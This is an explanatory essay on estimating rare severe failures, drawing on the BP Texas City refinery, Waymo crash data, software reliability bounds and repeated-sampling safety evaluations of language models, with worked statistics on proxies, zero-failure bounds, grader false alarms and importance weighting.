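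The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) explained why BP's injury rate didn't reflect its risk of leaks, fires and explosions. These can kill many people at once, while slips, falls and vehicle accidents usually hurt one worker at a time. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions also depends on different work, such as inspecting pipes, testing alarms and controlling pressure. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling these hazards, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". It added that other companies also used injury rates this way.

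BP also rewarded the wrong measure. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's incentive programs used only personal-safety figures. In 2003 the bonus formula stopped counting how many process-safety tasks the Texas City site had completed. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. Three people died at the site in 2004, but BP managers still raised the site's bonuses. A BP safety executive told investigators that senior leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace regulator also focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

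Texas City did have causes that could have produced both kinds of accident. Consultants who surveyed the site in late 2004 found that production pressure, time pressure and understaffing were major causes of accidents there. The injury rate could improve anyway because managers worked on personal injuries directly, through measures such as seat belt use that have no effect on the level of liquid in a tower. Workers told the consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe.

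One refinery can't show how often low injury rates accompany high explosion risk, especially one studied because it exploded. The panel's wider review helps a little. It found material deficiencies in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries, although BP's system for managing personal safety was relatively effective.

### Slips and leaks

Suppose a plant has 300 slips a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and three leaks a year, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Slips then cause 0.03 expected deaths a year and leaks cause 0.3.

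| Change at the plant | Incidents a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 0.33 |
| Halve slips | 153 (down 50%) | 0.315 (down 5%) |
| End leaks | 300 (down 1%) | 0.03 (down 91%) |
| Halve slips while leaks rise by 52% | 155 (down 49%) | 0.47 (up 43%) |

The last row uses the proportional rise in containment losses at Texas City. In that case, a manager who tracked total incidents would report a large improvement even though the plant had become much more dangerous.

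The same calculation works for any number of hazards. Let $n_i$ be the yearly number of incidents from hazard $i$, and $q_i$ the chance that one of them kills someone. With at most one death per incident, the totals are

$$N = \sum_i n_i, \qquad D = \sum_i n_i q_i$$

for incidents and expected deaths. Cutting hazard $i$ by a fraction $r$ reduces incidents by $r n_i/N$ and deaths by $r n_i q_i/D$. Dividing the second reduction by the first gives

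$$\frac{q_i}{D/N}$$

which is the hazard's deadliness relative to the average incident. The two reductions are equal only when this ratio is 1. In the example, the average incident has a 1 in 918 chance of killing someone. A slip is about a tenth as deadly as that, and a leak about 92 times as deadly.

Heinrich's stronger claim holds when all the incidents are about equally deadly, as with dropped wrenches. It also holds when a change reduces every hazard by the same proportion, as better staffing might. A campaign that targets the most frequent incidents usually meets neither condition.

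### Counting incidents that could have been severe

The example suggests that the plant should keep counting frequent events but choose them by what they could lead to. Safety managers call such events precursors. An evaluator selects them by asking how bad the result could credibly have been, regardless of the actual injury. The evaluator would count a wrench that falls 30 metres and hits nobody, but not a sprained ankle on a flat floor. At Texas City, the count would have included every time liquid rose above the range of the tower's gauge, even the many times when nothing else went wrong.

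For a customer-service agent, a wrong refund is a poor precursor of a wiped database. A blocked attempt to delete records is a better one, because the agent took a step that could have destroyed data and a permission check stopped it. Evaluators can apply the same reasoning to several safeguards in sequence.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends tracking both leading and lagging indicators. Leading indicators measure whether staff have taken the required precautions, such as inspecting equipment by the due date. Lagging indicators, such as near misses, record that something has already gone wrong. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel also asked BP to help develop a common set of both for the industry, so that companies could compare results. Leading indicators are available before any accident, but a completed inspection form doesn't prove anyone inspected the pipe.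 Investigators found that staff at Texas City had checked off startup steps they hadn't carried out.

One problem with precursor counts is that incidents close to the severe outcome are also rare. If the plant averages three independent leaks a year, about one year in 20 will have none and about one in 12 will have six or more, even if the plant hasn't changed. Earlier steps, such as a tank level drifting out of range, are more common and give a steadier count, but a smaller share of them would have ended in disaster.

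Choosing precursors also requires estimating how dangerous each kind of incident is. Ending leaks saves more lives than halving slips only if more than one leak in 200 is fatal. If only one in 1,000 were fatal, leaks would cause 9% of expected deaths, and halving slips would save more lives. Evaluators need to know which side of such a threshold a hazard falls on before they can decide which incidents to count.

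People may also stop reporting incidents. A Texas City planning document from March 2005 listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" among the site's risks. Reported near misses can therefore fall because workers are more afraid, or rise because they trust managers more. An automatic record, such as a log of tank levels or blocked commands, avoids much of this problem if someone reads it.

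### Small and large errors in language models

Tests of language models can quickly produce thousands of small and large errors without hurting anyone. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The questions covered eight subjects at five levels of difficulty. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A correct answer gets 0, a wrong year for a major event gets 2, and an invented court case presented confidently gets 4.

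Wang borrowed a formula from earthquake research, the Gutenberg–Richter relation:

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - b\,m$$

Here $N(M \ge m)$ is the number of errors with severity at least $m$, $a$ sets the overall number of errors, and the slope $b$ sets how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. With a slope of 1, errors of severity 3 or more are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or more. A smaller slope means a heavier tail, with severe errors making up a larger share of all errors.

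If all models had the same slope, their error rates alone would be enough to compare their severe errors. Wang counted pairs of models whose error rates differed by less than five percentage points but whose slopes had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. There were 31 such pairs out of 210 with the language-model judges and 85 with human scoring.

In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B have nearly identical error rates but different slopes, 0.655 and 1.122. However, they made the same number of severe errors. The table compares them with another pair, using Wang's results for a subset of about 4,000 questions.

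| Model | Error rate | Slope | Errors of severity 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 17 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 1.001 | 39 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 13 |

Llama made three times as many severe errors as Qwen, though their slopes are almost the same. The slope can mislead like this because Wang's method picks a separate cutoff for each model and ignores errors below it. In the full test, it used all of DeepSeek's errors, from 0.5 upward, but only Ministral's errors of 2.5 and above. With a cutoff of 0.5, Ministral's slope on the smaller set of questions is 0.53, lower than DeepSeek's.

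Direct counts of severe errors support Wang's general point better than the slope does. Wang found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates whose severe error counts differed by more than chance would explain. The count is also more useful than the slope for choosing between two models, as long as there are enough severe errors to count.

Wang also fitted each model's slope to its errors on the two easiest levels and used it to predict how many errors of severity 3 or more the model would make on the two hardest. He set two standards for success before the test. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts had to be at least 0.75, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. The predictions also had to be within a factor of 1.5 of the actual counts for at least 65% of models.

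The predictions failed both standards. The rank correlation was 0.44, and only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5. The other 17 were too low. Lowering the severity threshold to 2.5 raised the correlation to 0.64, but then only one prediction was within a factor of 1.5. Easy questions therefore gave some information about which models would make severe errors more often, but very little about how many they would make.

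On average, the slope was nearly the same for easy questions (0.92) as for hard ones (0.96). Wang concludes that hard questions made errors more common at every level of severity, an increase that couldn't be seen in the results from easy questions. The difference between a model's two slopes varied across models, with a standard deviation of 0.22, enough to change a prediction two points up the scale by a factor of 2.7. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating how likely events larger than any on record are, also depends on conditions staying similar.

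The types of error also differed with severity. Human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to retrieve a fact and none as fabrications. Among the most severe errors, 14% were retrieval failures and 39% were fabrications. This resembles the example of slips and leaks, since a developer who fixed wrong dates might leave invented court cases untouched. But part of the pattern comes from the scale itself, which defines its top two levels as fabrication.

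*ERRORQUAKE* is a single-author preprint, and several of its results depend on choices in the analysis. Wang reports that, among models that use all their parameters for every answer, larger ones had heavier tails. The correlation between size and slope was −0.56 with model-specific cutoffs but +0.84 with a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, which reverses the conclusion. Two of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, also had the highest direct counts of severe errors. The finding that larger models fail more severely is therefore unreliable.

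The judges were unreliable as well. A human checked 340 answers that the judges had scored 2 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. This rate ranged from 15% to 55% across models, so some apparent differences between models may come from judging errors. In a separate sample of 100 answers, the judges flagged every answer that a human considered severe, but most of the answers they flagged were not severe.

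The scale is also bounded, so it has the same weakness as Rabanser and colleagues' narrow severity weights. An invented statute gets the top score of 4 whether it appears in a trivia answer or a court filing.

### Checks for a proxy

Before relying on a proxy, an evaluator can check whether it shares causes with the severe outcome. The evaluator can start from severe cases, including near misses, and ask whether their causes would also have changed the proxy. At Texas City, the direct causes included a faulty level gauge and a vent without a flare, neither of which makes anyone more likely to slip. A proxy that fails this check could still predict severe outcomes for a while, but there is little reason to expect it to keep doing so once managers start trying to improve the proxy's numbers.

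The proxy should also correlate with the severe outcome across units, such as mines, factories or AI models. The evaluator should compare rates instead of totals, because a large mine will have more injuries and deaths than a small one even if both are equally safe. Ideally, the proxy comes from an earlier period than the outcome, as in Yorio's study. For AI models, the evaluator can also test whether errors on easy questions predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, which is where Wang's predictions failed.

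Correlation across units isn't enough for someone who plans to act on the proxy. Imagine one plant with 300 slips and three leaks a year and another with 600 slips and six leaks. Slip counts rank the plants correctly, since the second has twice the expected deaths. But if the second plant's managers halve its slips by laying non-slip flooring, its expected deaths will fall by only 5%.

To test whether reducing the proxy reduces severe outcomes, an evaluator has to reduce the proxy and measure both. A single plant has too few deaths for this, but a hundred plants like the one in the example would have about 33 a year. If deaths fell in proportion to incidents, halving slips at all of them would leave about 17 deaths, a drop large enough to stand out from ordinary year-to-year variation. The calculation by hazard predicts between 31 and 32, which would be indistinguishable from no change.

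AI developers can run this kind of experiment more cheaply. They can train one copy of a model to make fewer small errors, leave another unchanged, and give both the same hard questions. If small errors fall by half and severe ones barely change, the rate of small errors is a poor guide to whether training has made the model safer.

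## Working out how many trials a rare event needs

When no proxy is good enough, an evaluator has to test for the severe outcome directly. Suppose the customer-service company runs its agent on 1,000 test cases and the agent never wipes the database. The number of cases largely determines how much the company can learn from this result about the agent's wipe rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent wipes the database in any one case. The chance that $n$ independent cases all end without a wipe is $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the less likely a clean test becomes. Evaluators usually rule out any value of $p$ that would give a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value satisfies

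$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} \quad\text{or}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This $p$ is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean cases it is about 0.3%.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still possible | Events in a million uses at that rate | Events in a billion uses at that rate |
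|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But a company that tolerates one wipe in 100 million cases needs 300 million clean trials to show that its agent meets that limit. At a million cases a year, the company would need 300 years of ordinary business to collect them.

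The 95% means that a system with a rate above the bound would pass the test less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely different rates were before the test. At 99% confidence the evaluator needs about $4.6/p$ clean trials, and at 50% about $0.7/p$.

One failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. An evaluator can't avoid this by discarding failed tests and repeating the test until a run has no failures, because even a bad system will pass eventually.

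Good systems can also fail the test. An agent at the company's limit has a 5% chance of completing 300 million cases without a wipe, and an agent whose wipe rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. Developers therefore need a system much safer than the limit to be reasonably sure of passing.

### What the bound assumes

The formula multiplies the probabilities of individual cases, so it requires independent trials. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 cases by rewording 50 requests 20 times each. If the wording doesn't affect the agent's behavior, the test contains only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

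The system must also stay the same throughout the trials. If the company installs a new model after 900 of the 1,000 cases, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the new model, and they can't rule out a failure rate of up to 3%. The same applies when developers fix a failure. The earlier clean trials tested the old version, and counting them as evidence about the new one means assuming that the fix broke nothing else.

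A test's bound applies to real use only if the test contains each kind of case in the same proportion as real use does. Suppose only deletion requests can wipe the database, and they make up 1% of the test but 10% of use. The rate of wipes in use is then ten times the rate in the test, so the bound must also be multiplied by ten. If the test has no deletion requests, finding no wipes provides no evidence about how likely they are in use. The bound can also be too high, which is the safer error, when dangerous cases are more common in the test than in real use.

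### How many miles a driverless car needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

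Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles a fleet would need if it had some crashes, as any real one would.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', when it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

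The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release how safe driverless cars are in terms of deaths and injuries. The figure of 11 billion miles assumes a modest improvement. If driverless cars killed 80% fewer people, about 580 million miles would be enough to detect the difference.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since made this a practical question. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police-recorded crashes involving human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

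| Outcome of crash | Human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Death | no separate comparison | no separate comparison | too few miles |

The data support a statistical conclusion for each of the first three outcomes. Three serious crashes is a small count, but it is far below the human figure of 58. If that figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

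Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumed no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on tucson.com, describes the one fatal crash among those that Waymo reported to the federal road-safety agency between June 2025 and May 2026. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. If that were the only death in all those miles, rates up to about 1.7 per 100 million miles would still be possible, which is above the national rate of 1.09 for human drivers. Any other death would raise this limit. The comparison is also rough, since the national rate includes freeways and counts people killed, while Waymo counts its vehicles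 involved in crashes.

We can't infer the reduction in deaths from the 95% reduction in serious crashes either, because Waymo's advantage depends on the type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The reduction in deaths will depend on which types of crash kill people.

Results for single cities show why a percentage reduction in crashes should be reported with the number expected from human drivers. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta and 94% in San Francisco, but the Atlanta evidence is much weaker. In a June update, Waymo (2026) estimated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where its own cars had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. The zero-failure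 bound implies that a record of no serious crashes is convincing only once human drivers would have had about three. The expected number for human drivers had reached about 1.9 in Atlanta by the end of June. It was about 10 in Los Angeles, where Waymo also had no serious crashes.

Waymo's figures pool all its software releases because each release alone has too few miles to judge. They average over the company's history, weighted toward recent years, when it drove most. A new release could be more or less dangerous than that average.

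Waymo produced these comparisons itself, although its methods have passed peer review. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, close to Waymo's own result, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers report to police. The researchers based the second figure on 64 crashes and on their judgement of which minor incidents a human driver would have reported.

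The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company in the study had volunteered its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it covers every company that must report crashes. But this comparison can't show whether any company's crashes are rare.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem with software long before driverless taxis. Showing that a program meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one copy of the program, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

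In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined two ways around this. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but they showed that confirming such low failure rates this way still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will very rarely fail together. But the teams may find the same parts of the problem difficult and make the same mistakes, and ruling that out by experiment would also take an impractical number of tests.

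Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an evaluator knows only that a program has run for $t$ hours without failing, and began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. The chance that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing is then

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A program with 1,000 clean hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

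Evaluators usually have evidence besides the test results, such as a proof that part of the code is correct or the record of a similar system. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the test results by starting from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test. If the prior favours low failure rates, the evaluator needs fewer trials.

People may choose a prior that is too optimistic. Researchers in software reliability, including Strigini, developed conservative Bayesian inference to limit this risk. The evaluator makes only one or two claims about the failure rate, and the method uses the worst prior that fits them.

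Suppose the customer-service company's engineers are 90% confident that their agent wipes the database at most once in a billion cases, because a permission check blocks deletion. They make no claim about the other 10%. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at $\epsilon$, one in a billion, and the 10% just above the company's limit $p$ of one in 100 million. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the agent is within the limit is at least

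$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}$$

This reaches 95% after about 83 million trials without a failure, compared with 300 million for the zero-failure bound. The 95% here is a probability about the rate itself.

The method saves trials only because the engineers are already confident. It requires about 327 million trials if they start at 50% confidence, which saves nothing, and none if they start at 95%. A shorter test is also less likely to reveal that their confidence was misplaced. If the permission check has a flaw and the true rate is twice the limit, the agent still has a 19% chance of passing 83 million trials, compared with about 0.25% for 300 million.

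Relying on a prior is reasonable when its evidence is independent of the test and someone has looked for flaws in it. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This supports a prior that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. But the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal a new kind of crash that only software would cause.

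### Many prompts, many answers

Testing a language model involves sampling both prompts and answers, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Each prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it contains the failure. The failure rate in use is the average of these probabilities over the prompts that users send.

Suppose two models each fail once in 1,000 answers. Model E always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, while model F has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on every prompt. If an evaluator sends each model 10,000 different prompts, each will fail about ten times. If the evaluator instead sends 100 prompts 100 times each, F will still fail about ten times, but E has a 90% chance of not failing at all. For a model like E, those 10,000 answers count as only 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

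In general, let $M$ be the number of prompts, $N$ the number of answers to each, and $p_i$ the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{M} + \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{MN}$$

Extra answers to the same prompts shrink only the second term, so an evaluator who wants the overall rate should spend a fixed budget on new prompts. Repeating prompts helps show which ones can fail, which matters when many users send the same request or an attacker can keep trying. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

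*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers heat or shake a device to make its faults appear sooner. One such stress for a language model is raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Broadwater took 90 prompts from AIR 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories, and gave them to four models. The shallow test used three answers per prompt at temperature 0. The deeper test used 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another language model graded the answers.

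Two small models, Gemma 3n E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored similarly on the shallow test, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. But with 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences in reliability.

Repetition can't explain most of this contrast, because an average over three answers has the same expected value as an average over 100. Under Broadwater's scoring rules, the grades from the deeper test correspond to scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the shallow results for the same prompts. Some other difference between the tests, perhaps in the grading, probably explains the gap.

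The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma's rate is 2.5 times GPT-OSS's if incoherent answers count, 11.4 times if they don't, and 4.3 times if only harmful answers count. Raising the temperature did not reliably produce more failures. It made little difference to three of the models, and GPT-OSS failed less often at 0.8 than at 0.

Broadwater reports that estimates stabilize after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That is enough for failure rates of several percent, but 50 answers without a failure are still consistent with an elicitation probability of nearly 6%. Broadwater also warns that repeated answers may not be fully independent because they share a model and a server, so the calculated uncertainty may be too small.

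A follow-up study gives better evidence of what repetition adds. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran each of the 5,694 AIR 2024 prompts on two models, first five times and then 150 times in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with 5 answers per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate with 150 answers per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
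| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean in the first run that failed in the second | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |

The overall rate hardly changed, as the variance formula would suggest for so many prompts, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other. Gemma's rate of 0.63% is about a thirtieth of the rate Broadwater found in the earlier study. The two studies selected prompts differently and used different settings, and these differences evidently affect the rate far more than the number of repeats does.

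Asking every prompt 150 times took more than 850,000 answers per model. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore tested whether the first five answers could help them choose which prompts to repeat more times. They trained a statistical model to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, and used it to rank the prompts that had been clean in the first run. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top tenth failed in the second run, compared with 16.0% of all the clean prompts. Repeating only that top tenth would have found 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. A simpler rule, picking the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed, worked almost as well. It was 2.4 times as good as chance for Qwen and 1.7 times for Gemma.

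This is a useful way to search, but about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth. An evaluator also cannot treat the failure rate among the selected prompts as the rate for all prompts, because the method selects those most likely to fail.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

Broadwater puts the price of generating and grading 11,250 short answers from small models at about 95 cents. At that price, 300 million answers would cost about $25,000, though testing an agent that works through long tasks would cost far more. The evaluator would still need enough realistic prompts and a sufficiently accurate grader.

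Let $f$ be the grader's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags, and $c$ the share of real failures that it catches. If the true failure rate is $p$, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{cp}{cp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a severe failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, and the grader catches every one but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. A million answers will then produce about 10 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 100 is real. Reporting the raw count would overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold. The zero-failure bound is also useless on raw flags, because even a perfectly safe model would almost never get through a million answers without being flagged.

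Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't solve this. The evaluator would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about one in 100,000, which is the size of the rate being measured. Estimating it that precisely would take around 38 million answers already known to be harmless.

Real graders are often much worse than this one. Broadwater and Broadwater had a human check 200 of their automated grades. The grader flagged 76% of the answers the human considered failures, and 81% of its flags were correct. But nearly half of those 200 answers were failures. With the same false-alarm rate, a much smaller share of flags would be correct if failures were rare. Repetition makes this worse. If the grader wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 at random, and each prompt is answered 150 times, 14% of harmless prompts will appear to have a hidden failure.

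The usual remedy is a second review of every flagged answer. In the example, a person who spends two minutes on each of the 1,010 flags will need about 34 hours. If that person wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, ten false alarms will remain alongside the ten real failures, so half the confirmed cases will be wrong. A second person can reduce the number further, but an answer that misleads one reader is more likely to mislead another. Review time also grows with the number of trials. The customer-service company's 300 million trials would produce about 300,000 false alarms, which would take about 10,000 hours to review. If the agent is exactly at the limit, that review would find about three real wipes.

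Reviewing flags can't recover the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches a share $c$ of all failures, the zero-failure bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(cn)$, which is about $3.9/n$ at 76%. But the evaluator has to know $c$, which is hard to estimate by reading unflagged answers. In the example, a grader that catches 76% would miss two or three real failures in a million answers. Someone who reads 1,000 unflagged answers will almost certainly find none, and that result can't rule out a failure rate 300 times the true one.

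A better check is to mix known severe failures into the answers and count how many the grader flags. If it flags all of 100 planted failures, it probably misses no more than 3% of failures like those. It could still miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant.

Some severe outcomes can be detected without judging text. The customer-service company can run each trial on a copy of its database and count the records afterwards, which should produce very few false alarms. Harmful advice can't be detected with a similar count.

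## Drawing test cases in the proportions of real use

Even a perfect grader measures only how often a system fails on the test cases, which may be a poor match for real use. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared examples from agent benchmarks with statistics on US jobs. The benchmarks concentrated on software development, while most people's work is more varied.

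The proportions matter for safety scores too. A model that refuses 90% of requests for sexual content and 90% of requests for violent or extremist content looks equally safe on both. When Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests occur in real conversations, the expected exposure to harmful content differed about tenfold between the two categories. They suggest either sampling benchmark prompts in real proportions or reporting the adjusted figures beside the raw ones.

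### Correcting the proportions

An evaluator who knows how often each kind of case arises in use can correct a skewed test without running it again. With $u(x)$ as the share of use, $t(x)$ as the share of the test and $f(x)$ as the probability of failure, the failure rate in use is

$$F = \sum_x u(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x t(x)\,\frac{u(x)}{t(x)}\,f(x)$$

The second form multiplies and divides by $t(x)$, which changes nothing as long as $t(x)$ isn't zero. But it is an average over the test distribution, so test results can estimate it. The ratio $w(x) = u(x)/t(x)$ is the case's *importance weight*. If $y_i$ is 1 when test case $i$ fails and 0 when it doesn't, the corrected estimate from $n$ cases is

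$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,y_i$$

Replacing $y_i$ with the harm done in case $i$ gives the expected loss instead.

Take the company whose customers send nine refund requests for every address change, and suppose it tests 500 of each.

| | Refund requests | Address changes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 90% | 10% |
| Share of test | 50% | 50% |
| Importance weight | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Failures in 500 cases | 50 | 5 |
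| Weighted failures | 90 | 1 |

The weights turn the raw error rate of 5.5% into 9.1%, the rate in use.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because some cases now count for much more than others. If every result has variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $n$ results has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

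$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (500 × 1.8² + 500 × 0.2²), or about 610, so the estimate from the 1,000 skewed cases is about as precise as one from 610 cases drawn in the right proportions. If the test had contained only 10 refund requests and 990 address changes, each refund request would have a weight of 90 and the effective sample size would be about 12. One more failed refund request would then raise the estimate by nine percentage points.

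This formula can be too optimistic about severe failures. Suppose deletion requests are again 1% of the test but 10% of use, and only they can wipe the database. A test of 1,000 cases then has an effective sample size of 550, so if no wipes occur, the zero-failure bound might seem to be about 0.5%. But the test had only ten deletion requests, and ten trials without a wipe leave open a wipe rate of up to 26% on such requests, or 2.6% of all cases in use. The formula assumes that results vary equally in every group. When only one kind of case can fail severely, the evaluator should count how many cases of that kind the test contains.

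### When use is worse than the benchmark

The weights also show when a benchmark understates the failure rate. Their average over the test distribution is 1, so the difference between the failure rate in use, $F$, and the benchmark's error rate, $E$, is

$$F - E = \sum_x t(x)\,\bigl(w(x)-1\bigr)\,f(x) = \mathrm{Cov}_t(w, f)$$

This is the covariance, over the test distribution, between a case's weight and its probability of failure. It is positive when the system tends to fail more often on cases that the test underrepresents. In the refund example it is 3.6 percentage points.

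If the benchmark gives every task an equal share, this matches Gans's condition that use is heaviest on the tasks the system handles worst. Otherwise, the weight matters rather than the amount of use. A kind of request that makes up 1% of use and 0.1% of the test has a weight of 10, so it can push the failure rate in use above the benchmark's even though the organisation rarely receives it.

In Gans's bridge model, users' average error is the benchmark error multiplied by $1 + CV^2$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. The factor is 1.36 for spans of 2 and 8 metres. It is 2 if the pylons are placed at random, so a company that adopts a system whose benchmark error is just tolerable will get twice that error in use.

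The factor depends on assumptions that a real benchmark may not meet, for example that it tests every span equally and that error grows in proportion to span length. If an organisation has no usage records for reweighting category scores, Gans suggests reporting how widely error rates vary between categories, as a warning that the average may not hold in real use.

### Kinds of case that the test leaves out

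If a kind of case never appears in the test, $t(x)$ is zero, so the weight is undefined and there are no results to multiply by it. A *missed mode* is a rare kind of case that has a high failure rate and occurs in use but not in the test. Two systems that differ only in how they handle deletion requests will get the same results on a test with no such requests, so no calculation on those results can distinguish them.

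Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this into a criterion. A benchmark settles a decision only if every system that could have produced the same results calls for the same decision. In controlled experiments, their prediction intervals, built from benchmark data, contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the response the benchmark measured, but 10.07% of the time for an unmeasured response that mattered in deployment. This failure came from a missing measurement rather than a missing kind of case, and the experiments show how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

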